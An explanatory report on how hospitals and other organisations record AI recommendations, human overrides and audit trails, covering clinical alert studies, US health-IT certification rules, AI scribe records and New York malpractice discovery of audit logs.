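# Recording AI recommendations and human overrides in decision records

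## What a decision record contains and who reads it

A decision record is everything an organisation keeps about one decision: the formal file, the notes in it and the related system logs. Staff at hospitals, lenders, insurers and public agencies now often decide with an AI output on the screen, meaning a score, flag, prediction or recommendation that a system produced for that case. The system may be a machine-learning model or a short list of fixed rules. A human decision that differs from the output is an override, and one that matches it is agreement, whether or not the person considered the output.

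In an invented case, a man of 58 comes to an emergency department short of breath. Software at the triage desk scores him 82 out of 100 based on his age, heart rate, temperature and main complaint. Any score above 75 produces the recommendation "very urgent", but the triage nurse records him as "standard". Three hours later he collapses in the waiting room. When hospital staff open his file, they find one line, "Triage category: standard". Nobody reading that line can tell that a score existed, or whether the nurse had a good reason to override it.

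### The items of a full record

A full record of those few minutes would contain the eight items below. The right-hand column shows what a reader can no longer do if that item is removed and the rest are kept. This test comes from *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), in which an independent researcher tries to derive what any decision record must contain.

| Item | In the triage case | What a reader cannot establish without it |
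|---|---|---|
| AI output | Score 82, suggestion "very urgent" | Whether the nurse departed from anything |
| System version | Release 3.1, cut-off 75 | What a score of 82 meant that day, and whether a faulty release produced it |
| Inputs | Heart rate 118, temperature, age, complaint | Whether the score rested on a typing error, or missed something the nurse knew |
| Display and opening | Score on screen at 14:06, details opened at 14:07 | Whether the nurse could have seen the score, and whether she looked |
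| Prior view | "Standard", entered before the score appeared | Whether the score changed her mind |
| Decision | "Standard", with the nurse's name | What there is to judge, and who answers for it |
| Reason | "Heart rate 84 after ten minutes' rest, used inhaler on the way in" | Whether the downgrade was a judgment or a slip |
| Time of each item | 14:05 to 14:09 | Whether the score arrived before the decision, and the reason before the collapse |

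The version is the easiest item to forget. If the supplier raises the cut-off from 75 to 85 in a later version, a reader who checks the old score against the new cut-off will find no override.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) draws on English administrative law and arrives at much of the same list. It calls for organisations to log a model's inputs and outputs, what the user saw on screen and how it was presented, the version and the time. It also insists on recording what actually happens, since daily practice often differs from the written procedure.

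Most of this takes staff no effort. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish passive record-keeping, in which a system logs events automatically, from active record-keeping, in which a person supplies what the system cannot capture. Passive records include the audit trail, which logs who opened, entered or changed what in a computer system, and when. US regulations require every electronic health record to have one, as *Applying Machine Learning Techniques to Implementation Science* notes, and courts in malpractice suits have had to rule on who may obtain it. The nurse's prior view and her reason are active records, which she has to type at a busy desk while the next patient waits.

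Published lists of what to keep can leave out these two items. In *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated checks against the EU's AI Act, a log should contain the system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags, with a link to the system version. Such a log would show what the triage software did, but not why the nurse disagreed with it. The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) mostly covers the system as a whole, such as which technology an agency uses, where the data come from and what the risks are. It does tell agencies to keep all records they create with AI, but no item on its list concerns what an individual official saw on a particular file or why that official departed from it.

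### Produced, seen, relied on

A log line with the score in it proves that the software ran, but not that the nurse saw the score or relied on it. Investigators who have only the log line are tempted to assume she did both.

*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) shows that doctors often don't use a risk score that software has produced for them. The software estimated each kidney patient's risk of losing a transplanted kidney within a year and put the estimate in a separate tab of the health record, one click away, with no alert for high scores. The researchers hoped that doctors who had the estimate would talk to more patients about what to do if the transplant failed. Of the patients whose doctors had it, 14 of 36 recalled such a conversation, against 16 of 40 in the control group. In a survey after the trial,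 one physician reported using the score every time, and all the others reported using it in 30% of visits or fewer. Low use is one possible explanation for the null result. Another is that conversations in the control group were far more common than the researchers had planned for, which weakened the trial's power to detect a difference. Physicians' recollection is also a less precise measure of use than a log of each opening. Still, the presence of a score in those files usually did not mean that a doctor had considered it.

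The gap also affects the override rate, the share of AI outputs that people depart from, because a decision that departs from an unopened score still counts as an override. Suppose the hospital's software produces 1,000 scores in a month and nurses open 200 of them. The final category differs from the suggestion in 150 cases, and the nurse had opened the score in only 20 of those. The override rate is 15% of the scores produced (150 of 1,000), or 10% of the scores opened (20 of 200). A supervisor who gets either figure without its denominator cannot tell whether the nurses distrust the software or ignore it.

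Reliance is harder to establish than sight, because it depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Experimenters deal with this by asking twice. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, had 46 people decide online whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then again with AI advice. They sorted the answers by an existing scheme. A person who began right and received wrong advice could hold firm (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). A person who began wrong and received right advice could switch (correct AI reliance) or hold firm (incorrect self-reliance). Two fractions summarise the result, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines them in the same way:

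- relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)
- relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Neither fraction includes cases in which the person's first view already matched the advice. Von Felten and colleagues draw no inference from these cases, because the person may have relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

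An ordinary file holds only the final decision, so nobody can compute either fraction from it. Two nurses might both accept "very urgent" for the man with the score of 82, one having already reached that view by looking at him, the other having thought he seemed fine but deferred to the score. Their entries would be identical. In most files, then, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, looks the same as careful agreement. Recording the prior view would distinguish the two nurses but not show which was right, because a triage desk, unlike the experimenters, does not know the correct diagnosis from the start.

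### Reasons written at the time and afterwards

Suppose the nurse did have a reason. She may have typed it at 14:09, or she may have given it to an investigator three weeks later, when she knew the man had collapsed. Her words could be the same and true either way, but Brandes argues that a reader cannot tell the later version from a rationalisation. US courts apply a related rule to public agencies. As Brandes describes a 2020 Supreme Court decision, judges consider only the grounds an agency invoked when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones.

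An account reconstructed after the fact can still be evidence. If the reason field is empty, an investigator still has to hear the nurse, and can check the monitor's log to see whether it shows the second heart rate of 84 that she describes. The trade publication IDM therefore goes too far in calling such reconstruction "opinion, not evidence".

A record written promptly can still be false. Brandes wrote a set of automatic checks for decision records, including one that flags any record dated more than 24 hours after the decision, and then constructed a false record that passed them all. A program that reads only the record will give the same result for a true account and an invented one of the same form. To establish that the record is true, somebody has to inspect the items it cites or find a second record, such as the monitor's log, from a party the decider does not control.

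A sincere reason can also be useless. Brandes looked at 25 statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database to explain why they had restricted content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny and a language model coded it, though Brandes checked the coding, so the proportion means little beyond these statements. But "clinical judgment" in the nurse's reason field would have the same defect, and software that only checks for an empty field would not catch it.

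Whether the nurse has to write anything may depend on whether she follows or overrides the AI's recommendation. A reason requirement is a rule or screen that makes the decision-maker enter a reason, and it can cover overrides, agreement or both. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), guidance from the federation of US state medical boards, treats overrides and agreement differently. A physician who deviates from the AI's recommendation should document the rationale and be ready to defend it. One who follows the recommendation should be "prepared to provide" a rationale, which is a weaker requirement than documenting it. Under the guidance, physicians also may not ignore an output once it exists and must document how they used it. A physician could still satisfy much of the guidance by writing a full paragraph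 for each override and only a bare mention for each agreement.

### The readers

Scholars of accountability who follow the political scientist Mark Bovens use "actor" for the person who owes an explanation and "forum" for the body that may demand one. The triage nurse has several forums that want different things.

The doctor who takes over at three o'clock wants a short statement of what the category rests on and what would overturn it. Brandes includes two questions that suit this reader: what does a status not establish, and what must stay true for it to hold? From the entry "Standard, provided heart rate stays below 100", the doctor would have known to measure it again. The patient or his family will want to know why he waited, whether a computer had a part in it, and where to complain.

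The nurse's supervisor reads many files to find nurses who never open the score or who repeat the same reasons word for word. A regulator is less concerned with any one nurse than with whether the hospital followed its own procedure and whether one software release misjudged patients in twenty hospitals at once, so the version number is more useful to it than most of the reasons.

Courts see decision records well after the decision and use them to assign responsibility, so they care about who knew what, and when. They get this material largely through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and data. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. The review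 also cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that identify AI use as a possible factor. It endorses his advice that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an output.

Finally, the developer learns most from cases where a person disagreed with the software. If someone downgrades a case and notes that the heart rate had settled, that suggests the software should wait for a second reading. Without a note, the developer can't tell why the case was downgraded.

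One file will not serve all of these people equally well. Cobbe, Lee and Singh note that the person subject to a decision may need different information from a court that has to assign liability. They warn that incomplete records can lead readers to the wrong fault, while recording everything overwhelms readers and puts private data at risk. Organisations can respond by giving each reader a different part. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal about decisions at AI laboratories, would let an outside supervisor read the whole record and the public read a summary. It would withhold objectors' names from the public so that junior staff can object without suffering for it. Names and reasons also serve different purposes. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes understanding a government decision from identifying who is responsible for it. A hospital that logs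 the nurse's name without a reason can identify who was responsible but can learn very little from the decision.

### Deciding with the record in mind

The usual argument for keeping all this is that without it nobody can be held responsible for the man's three hours in the waiting room. The supplier can claim that its software flagged him, the nurse can claim that she never saw the flag, and no one can disprove either claim. The opposite worry is that people who know others will read the record start to make decisions with the record in mind.

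There is some evidence that record-keeping changes behaviour, for better and worse. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive; some described colleagues who had become more careful. Twenty-two said that employees had changed their behaviour, and 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One respondent described people who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. These are self-reports about record-keeping in general from people with software experience, and they do not measure whether anyone decided a case differently. Experiments that record people's use of advice come closer to measuring that.

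Caputo lists defensive documentation and delay among the burdens that decades of procedure have imposed on US agencies. A triage nurse might protect herself without writing anything extra. If she must type a reason to downgrade the score of 82 but not to accept it, accepting it saves her time and perhaps trouble later. Asking her to record her view before she sees the score would show whether she does this, but it would also preserve every first guess she was right to abandon, and a lawyer could read those out years later. A nurse who thinks of this may wait for the score before she commits to a view.

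## Drug alerts and AI outputs in electronic health records

Hospital software asked doctors why they overrode its warnings long before it produced machine-learning scores. Drug-interaction alerts, for example, warn that two of a patient's drugs may do harm in combination. They use a fixed table of drug pairs rather than machine learning. Because prescribers have overridden these alerts for years, researchers have been able to compare the reasons prescribers gave with the patients' charts.

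### One alert, from rule to log

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, is admitted to hospital with a urinary infection. Her doctor orders co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The software compares the new drug with every drug on the patient's list and finds the pair marked "severe" in its table. It then checks the hospital's settings, which suppress warnings below a chosen severity so that staff don't see dozens a day. This warning is severe enough to be shown, so a box opens before the doctor can sign the order.

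The box names both drugs and describes the risk in a line or two. The doctor can remove the antibiotic, or keep it and choose a reason from a menu: "will monitor", "benefit outweighs risk", "patient has tolerated this combination", or "other", with space to type. She picks "will monitor" and signs four seconds after the box opened.

When the doctor overrides the alert, the software logs the alert's identifier, the two drugs, her name, the time, the word "override" and a code for the reason. The next doctor will read her progress note, which contains none of this. The pharmacist who checks the order may see the reason if the hospital has set up the screen that way. Two days later, a colleague who wonders about the antibiotic will find both drugs on the medication list but no sign of the warning.

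If the doctor had removed the antibiotic, the menu would not have appeared. The chart would show some other antibiotic, and only the log would contain the order she abandoned. Doctors here have to give a reason when they override an alert, but not when they follow it.

Printouts are harder to work from. Sittig and Wright (2023), in *Identifying a Clinical Informatics or Electronic Health Record Expert Witness*, explain that printed records look different from the screens clinicians used, repeat information, and often group entries by document type instead of by time. Even establishing an accurate timeline often requires an expert who can read the audit logs. Lawyers ask these experts, among other things, how long a clinician stayed on a particular screen and whether the decision support contributed to the harm. A log may record the time on a screen to the second. Four seconds on the warfarin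 warning suggests that the doctor did not read it closely, but a doctor who has seen the same warning two hundred times may not need longer.

### Whether the reasons hold up

The menu of override reasons limits what a doctor can tell a later reader. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured Override Reasons for Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Electronic Health Records*, collected the menus of ten US sites and found 177 different reasons. One site offered 3 and another 100, and many menus included reasons unrelated to drug interactions. Three kinds of reason accounted for 78% of overrides: the prescriber would monitor or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

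The last two mostly restate the decision, since a doctor who keeps both drugs presumably thinks the benefit outweighs the risk. "Will monitor" is more useful to a reader because it commits the doctor to a follow-up that, if done, will appear in the chart. For the woman on warfarin, the chart would show an order for a clotting test within a few days.

Slight and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, looked for such traces in primary care clinics affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates for interaction alerts and reviewed the charts for eight overrides by each, 496 in all. They judged 338 of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of those, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but the charts showed monitoring in only 43. In 78 of the 496 overrides, prescribers stated that the patient had already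 taken the two drugs together, but the reviewers found no evidence of it.

A lack of evidence in the record for earlier use doesn't prove that a prescriber made it up. The patient may have taken the drugs under another clinic's care and mentioned it during the consultation. The missing monitoring is harder to explain, though some patients may have had their tests elsewhere. The sample consists of prescribers who often override alerts, so the proportions probably don't describe prescribers in general. The reviewers had judged all 121 of these decisions appropriate, so the log can contain a false reason for a sound decision. Some prescribers may have picked whichever option closed the alert fastest.

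*Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018), the best-known study of hospital inpatients, covers three years of alerts at one teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate across all the alert types in the study, but the figure was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and only 2% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. If the hospital had told its doctors to override fewer alerts without distinguishing between types, it would have discouraged many appropriate overrides.

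All of this work concerns fixed rules, and the rates do not apply to AI outputs. A reviewer can look up what co-trimoxazole does to warfarin, but not what a sepsis score of 58 means for a particular patient, and so has to judge the whole case, usually knowing whether sepsis developed. The finding about monitoring is still relevant to AI tools, because a hospital that puts the same kind of menu under an AI recommendation should expect some of the same four-second answers. The hospital could check those answers as Slight and colleagues did, or have the software offer the blood test on the same screen whenever a doctor picks "will monitor".

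### A score that refreshes silently

Suppose the hospital also runs a machine-learning model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model recalculates the risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs and laboratory results. The latest score appears in one column of the ward's patient list and turns orange above 50, but no pop-up box opens, however high the score is.

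The woman with the urinary infection spends 20 hours on the ward, during which the model produces 80 scores for her. At 02:10 the night doctor opens the list and the score is 31. At 02:25 it rises to 58. When the doctor opens the list again at 04:00, the score has dropped to 47, and she orders nothing. At 09:00 the score is 91 and the patient is on her way to intensive care.

An investigator will find no record of an override, because the doctor never had to accept or reject the score. To find out whether she saw an orange number, the investigator has to compare the 15-minute history of scores with the audit trail, which shows when she opened the list. If the hospital has kept both, the investigator can work out that she probably never saw a score above 50. If the system stores only the most recent score, the investigator will find a score of 91 and no response from the doctor, and may conclude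 that she ignored it.

Hospitals set up these systems in different ways. In the two invented cases, the items of a full record would survive as follows.

| Item | Interaction alert | Silent sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| AI output | In the alert log (here the output of a fixed rule) | All 80 values or only the last, depending on the settings |
| System version | Recoverable if the hospital dates its updates to the drug table | Recoverable only from the supplier's release history |
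| Inputs | Both drugs, on the medication list | Vital signs and laboratory results, perhaps with later corrections |
| Display and opening | Logged, since the box interrupts the order | Opening of the list logged, but not the number on it |
| Prior view | The order as entered before the warning | None |
| Decision | Order kept or removed | None, unless the doctor orders something |
| Reason | A menu code, for overrides only | None, unless the doctor writes a note |
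| Time of each item | All in one row | In separate logs that somebody has to match |

Unlike most decision records, the alert log shows what the doctor wanted before the warning as well as after it, because she had to order the antibiotic before the warning could appear. No equivalent step recorded her view before she saw the sepsis score, so there is no way to tell whether a score of 31 reassured her or made no difference.

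A hospital could make the silent score easier to trace by putting it behind a click, since each click would leave an entry in the audit trail. But doctors might then rarely use the score, as happened in the kidney-transplant trial by Osmanodja and colleagues. An interrupting alert at 50 would force a decision and could require a reason, but it would give doctors another box to dismiss. A simpler fix is to store the score shown each time somebody opens the list. This adds no work for the doctor and establishes what she could have seen, though not what she thought of it.

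### What US certification rules require

Hospitals usually buy health-record software rather than design these logs themselves. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) decides what that software must be able to do to earn federal certification. Providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software by 2024.

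The current requirements for decision support come from the HTI-1 rule, which developers had to meet by the end of 2024. It divides decision support into "evidence-based" interventions, which are broadly fixed rules that people have written from guidelines or research, and "predictive" ones, which rely on models that learn from data. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires that users be able to give electronic feedback on evidence-based interventions. A limited group of staff must be able to export this feedback in a computable format that includes at least the intervention, the action taken, the user's feedback "if applicable", the user, the date and the location.

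The rule contains no equivalent for predictive interventions. A developer can therefore get software certified even if it gives doctors nowhere to record that they disagree with a sepsis score. The omission is odd because a hospital can usually find out why a rule-based alert fired by reading its logic, but often has to learn from clinicians where a model goes wrong.

Even where the feedback requirement applies, the minimum export omits the inputs, the software version and the time of day, and the words "if applicable" mean that the reason may be missing too. The rule also covers only what the software can do, so it does not require a hospital to export anything or a doctor to type anything. Gerke and Simon (2025) similarly note in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* that HTI-1's transparency requirements apply to developers and typically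 not to physicians.

The feedback requirement may not cover the warfarin alert. It applies to interventions that designated staff select, which the rule describes as "in addition to" drug-drug and drug-allergy checks. Read literally, that wording excludes the checks from the requirement. Even so, all ten sites in the study by Wright and colleagues had menus of override reasons for interaction alerts, so developers and hospitals evidently find such menus worth having.

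HTI-5, a later rule, started out as a much bigger change. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the criteria that the December 2025 proposal would have removed, including three that support the audit trail. These cover recording events in a tamper-resistant log, producing audit reports, and auditing actions on health information. A developer could have dropped all three and kept its certification. ONC received more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep both the security criteria and the decision-support requirements unchanged. The association warned that removing the security criteria could shift risk and cost from developers to providers.

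ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. The rule removes 14 of the 60 criteria instead of the proposed 34 and keeps all the privacy and security criteria, including the three on auditing. It also keeps the feedback requirement for evidence-based interventions under a new paragraph number, as National Law Review confirms. ONC did not extend that requirement to predictive tools.

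The final rule removes the "source attributes", a set of descriptions that HTI-1 required for each decision-support tool. For a predictive tool, these included its intended use, when users should not rely on it, the data behind it, any outside validation and measures of its performance. Certification also no longer requires developers to analyse and manage each predictive tool's risks. One of ONC's reasons was that developers had reported little engagement from clinical users.

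Source attributes describe a tool rather than any single decision, so removing them does not change the log of the woman's case, but it does affect whoever later has to interpret that log. To judge whether the doctor should have acted on a score of 58, an investigator would want to know how often patients with that score turn out to have sepsis, and whether the developer advised against using the model on patients like her. Such a description may be useful to an investigator two years later even if a doctor on a night shift never opens it. Hospital and clinician groups objected for a different reason, that providers would now have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Until then, a hospital that wants these descriptions,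 or a feedback field for its sepsis model, has to negotiate for them in its contract with the developer.

### What clinicians should write down

Because the software rules contribute so little, records depend heavily on what professional bodies and lawyers tell clinicians to write. The Federation of State Medical Boards asks for fuller documentation of overrides than of agreement. Dan Silverboard, a health care lawyer at Holland & Knight, goes further. In an interview for Shryock's *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (2026), he advises physicians to document whether they used AI, whether they followed or overrode its recommendation, and why.

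Silverboard mentions North Carolina among the states with legislation or board guidance on the subject. He also describes a Texas statute that requires providers who record visits with AI to verify that the resulting record is accurate. A physician could comply without writing down what she thought of any recommendation. California requires providers to disclose when generative AI has written a message to a patient about clinical matters, but Gerke and Simon note that the requirement does not apply if a physician has read and reviewed the message. A clinic that relies on this exemption would be wise to keep some proof of the review beyond a log entry showing that the physician pressed "send", which is weak evidence that she read the message.

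Documenting agreement matters most when the recommendation turns out to be wrong. One of the two main risks Silverboard sees is that providers will sign off on whatever the software recommends. He adds that many vendor contracts require a physician to sign off and include broad disclaimers of liability. The signature then helps the vendor argue that the physician made the decision, even if she spent only two seconds on it. A sentence in the record about what she checked would help her show that she had exercised judgment.

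However, doctors could not follow this advice for every output. The sepsis model produced 80 scores for one patient in 20 hours. A doctor with 25 such patients would have to account for 2,000 scores, nearly all of them low. Hospitals would probably have the software insert a stock phrase, such as "AI sepsis score reviewed and considered", and the record would then contain thousands of false statements. It makes more sense to ask for a reason only when a score crosses the threshold or when the doctor acts on it. A later section describes a trial that tested whether requiring written justifications for antibiotics changes what doctors prescribe.

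Clinicians also need to know where to write their reasons. If a ward doctor types "pain explains the fast heart rate, no other sign of sepsis" in her progress note, the morning team will read it, but the same words in a feedback box may go only to the people who maintain the model. The medical boards are concerned with the patient's record, whereas ONC's feedback requirement leads to an export for a limited group of staff, so a doctor who has filled in either the note or the feedback box may still have left the other blank.

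### Drafts, transcripts and confidence scores

AI outputs also include draft clinical notes. An AI scribe records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, then drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. The draft is a recommendation about what the record should contain, which the doctor accepts by signing it unchanged or overrides by editing it. Comparing the draft with the signed note shows which the doctor did, but only if the hospital keeps the draft.

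Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), written for hospitals' in-house lawyers, lists the records that an AI-transcribed visit can produce: audio, a transcript, summaries, draft notes and system logs. Each carries its own disclosure risks. The hospital has to decide which belong to the legal medical record, the part of a patient's data that it designates as official and releases on request.

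Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, a firm that advises health systems, would limit how much AI material goes into the clinical record. Alaap Shah sorts the material into three groups. Content that a clinician has reviewed goes into the record. Drafts and advisory output follow a retention policy, which can include deletion. System logs and confidence scores go into a separate technical file that shows how the organisation managed the risk. His colleague James Flynn asks whether an output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. He argues for a clean clinical note because excess AI material makes it less clear, and he warns that keeping too much creates legal risk in litigation.

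Short notes help doctors find the important facts quickly, but a clean narrative is also convenient for a hospital that expects to defend it. Flynn's test is hard to apply in practice because someone has to know whether the output informed the decision, and later disputes are often about exactly that. The test also works poorly for rejected outputs. A doctor who dismisses a suggested diagnosis of pneumonia might truthfully claim that it did not inform her decision, yet the medical boards' guidance asks her to document the departure.

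Confidence scores raise the same difficulty. Rejecting a pneumonia suggestion that the software rated 51% likely is a different decision from rejecting one it rated 97% likely. If the clinician saw the percentage, a reader needs it to judge her decision and should be able to retrieve it with the note. If she never saw it, it can reasonably go in the technical file. Whether the clinician saw an item is therefore a better guide to where it belongs than whether it is a score, a prompt or a draft. Shah's separate file can work this way if each entry includes the patient's identifier and the time, so that a reader can match it to the decision.

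The opposing view is that hospitals are destroying valuable evidence. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's post about an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete AI transcripts once the doctor has finalised the note. The main reason given is fear of malpractice suits. The transcripts are kept long enough for the note to be edited but deleted before lawyers would typically file a claim. Institutions have not published their policies, so the estimate is informed hearsay from colleagues and professional networks. The post encourages patients to record their own visits.

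Suppose a patient tells his doctor that his chest feels tight when he climbs stairs. The AI drafts a note that says "denies chest pain", the doctor signs it without noticing the error, and six months later the patient has a heart attack. A transcript of the visit would let an investigator see that the software made the error and the doctor failed to correct it. Without the transcript, the investigator would have only a signed note that contradicts the patient's account. In another case, a transcript could protect the doctor by showing that the patient never mentioned the symptom. Lawyers who treat every extra document as a danger to their client tend to leave this out.

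Gerke and Simon worry that if a hospital destroys a recording before anyone has properly checked the transcript, physicians must rely on memory to find errors, and a false statement can stay in the chart and mislead the patient's other doctors for years. They also explain that a hospital might want to destroy recordings because a voice is hard to make anonymous and a patient may not want a recording of some subjects to exist at all. In a hypothetical case they discuss, a patient who planned to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms reluctantly agrees to be recorded and then doesn't ask, so even a complete record of the visit would omit the fact that mattered most to her doctor.

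The law leaves much of this to the hospital. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets patients obtain and amend their "designated record set", the records a provider uses to make decisions about them. McDermott's *All About AI Scribes* advises that a recording or transcript may belong to this set, depending on how and when the provider uses it, but that patients have no right to drafts. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* tells providers to settle the matter in a written policy, so a patient's access to a recording or transcript may depend on a policy they have never seen.

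The vendor may also hold a copy. How long it keeps recordings depends entirely on the vendor, according to *Virtual Scribing*, a guide in the regional trade magazine Midwest Medical Edition. One leading company reported keeping them for a year, although the trend is towards shorter periods. If a hospital deletes its transcripts after a week, the audio may still exist on a vendor's server. For this reason, Foley & Lardner advise hospitals to settle ownership, retention and deletion in their vendor agreements. *Always On*, guidance from the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, also recommends consulting a lawyer about the discovery rules, which determine whether a patient's lawyer can obtain logs that a hospital has kept outside the official record.

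## Malpractice suits over electronic audit trails

If the woman with the high sepsis score dies and her family sues the hospital, their lawyer will first ask for her chart, which arrives as a PDF or a stack of paper. Software compiles the chart from a much larger database, so it can run to more than a thousand pages and still omit the scores, the warnings and any record of who opened what. In *Diagnosing and Treating Legal Ailments of the Electronic Health Record*, Artigliere, Brouillard and colleagues (2017) object that the healthcare community relies too heavily on defining its own "legal health record". They also warn that users can change some settings at will, including ones that affect the integrity of the record.

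To get access to the database, the lawyer sends the hospital a written demand naming the logs and dates she wants. The hospital will usually object that the demand is irrelevant, too broad or too costly. If the two sides can't agree, she asks the judge to order the hospital to hand over the logs. She can also question hospital staff under oath in a deposition and subpoena records from a company outside the suit, such as the software supplier.

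In federal court, the data must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportional. The judge weighs how much the data would help against the cost of producing them, and considers what is at stake and which side has access to the information. New York's statute requires full disclosure of everything "material and necessary". Judges there read "necessary" as needful rather than indispensable, and they also weigh the need against the burden. Most malpractice suits are in state courts, so the state's test usually matters more.

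### What New York judges ask for

New York's main trial court is the Supreme Court. Appeals go to the Appellate Division, whose four regional departments have not all worded the test for audit trails the same way.

In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), Jose Vargas developed gangrene after foot surgery and lost his leg from the knee down. He alleged that the hospital had treated the complication too late, and he asked for the audit trail covering the 17 days from the date of the operation. The trial court refused twice. Its first order classified the audit trail as metadata (data about the record) and required "good cause" to produce it.

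The Second Department reversed. It held that Vargas had to show only that this part of the audit trail was "reasonably likely to yield relevant evidence", and it rejected any higher threshold. He met the test because the log would bear directly on his care after the operation and would let his lawyer check whether the file was complete and unaltered. He had good reason to doubt that, since the hospital had already presented an incomplete file as complete. The short period covered by his request also helped him. The hospital's vice president of information technology swore that compiling the log would be "time-consuming", but the judges found her affidavit insufficient to show an undue burden.

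Trial judges in Manhattan often start from a rule that sounds stricter. In *Banker v Scherl* (2025), Justice John Kelley of the Supreme Court, New York County, wrote that an audit trail is generally not material to a malpractice suit. The plaintiff must show, "beyond mere conjecture", that it contains relevant information she cannot get elsewhere, such as from the chart or depositions. According to a 2025 trial ruling published by the New York State Unified Court System, the First Department, which hears Manhattan appeals, denies that *Vargas* changed the law.

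Sean Banker and his co-plaintiff passed the stricter test by pointing to specific gaps, inconsistent dates, apparently altered entries and a scan report that described Banker as a woman. In another 2025 ruling from the New York State Unified Court System, the judge found that the plaintiffs had not yet made the required showing, even though they complained that one office note lacked the electronic signature found on the others.

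Courts may also order audit trails when the parties dispute timing. An April 2026 order published by the New York State Unified Court System (2026) concerned a patient who left a hospital and died by suicide. His widow and a doctor disagreed about whether the hospital knew of his suicidal history. The judge ordered 37 days of audit trail to show when staff had entered the psychiatric consultations and whether anyone had changed the records after his death. Berman (2019) had already noted in *Audit Trail 'Meta Data' Leaves Tell-Tale Signs in Medical Malpractice Actions* that courts order logs covering discrete periods, and that they do so when timing is disputed or the chart has gaps.

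The Appellate Division, Fourth Department, puts more weight on whether the medical record is intact. In *Wright v. Stephens* (2025), the court reinstated a complaint against a nurse and a hospital and ordered a new trial. *Harms v Lewis* (2026), also from the Fourth Department, cites *Wright* and *Vargas* for the rule that a plaintiff can obtain audit trails by establishing "legitimate questions" about whether the defendant withheld or altered parts of the record.

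Florence Harms's request for a hospital's audit trails succeeded only on the second attempt. In 2023 the Fourth Department upheld the dismissal of her first motion because she had offered only conjecture, the chart already showed much of what she wanted, and hospital representatives had sworn that the audit trails were no longer available. While that appeal was pending, her lawyers questioned some of those representatives under oath. Their answers contradicted central parts of their affidavits, suggested that some of the data might still exist, and showed that they did not fully know how the hospital kept its logs.

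On this new evidence, a second judge ordered the hospital to produce its retention policies, audit trails from its storage system, and witnesses who understood them. The Fourth Department affirmed in April 2026. It reviewed the order only for abuse of discretion, so *Harms* allows judges to order production on such evidence but does not require them to.

### Logs that no longer exist

A hospital's duty to preserve evidence begins when it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. It must then suspend routine deletion, a step called a litigation hold. A letter from a lawyer for a patient's family would trigger the duty. An unexpected death might too, though the hospital could argue that most deaths never lead to a suit.

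If a hospital overwrites its sepsis scores after 90 days and the plaintiff's lawyer doesn't write until the eighth month, the scores are already gone. The hospital has probably broken no duty if nobody had reason to expect a suit during those 90 days. A lawyer who writes earlier should name the score history, the alert log and the model version, because a letter that mentions only "medical records" may never reach the team that runs the model.

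Penalties for losing data differ between courts. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic data were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. New York state judges can give a similar instruction, called an adverse inference, even for negligent loss.

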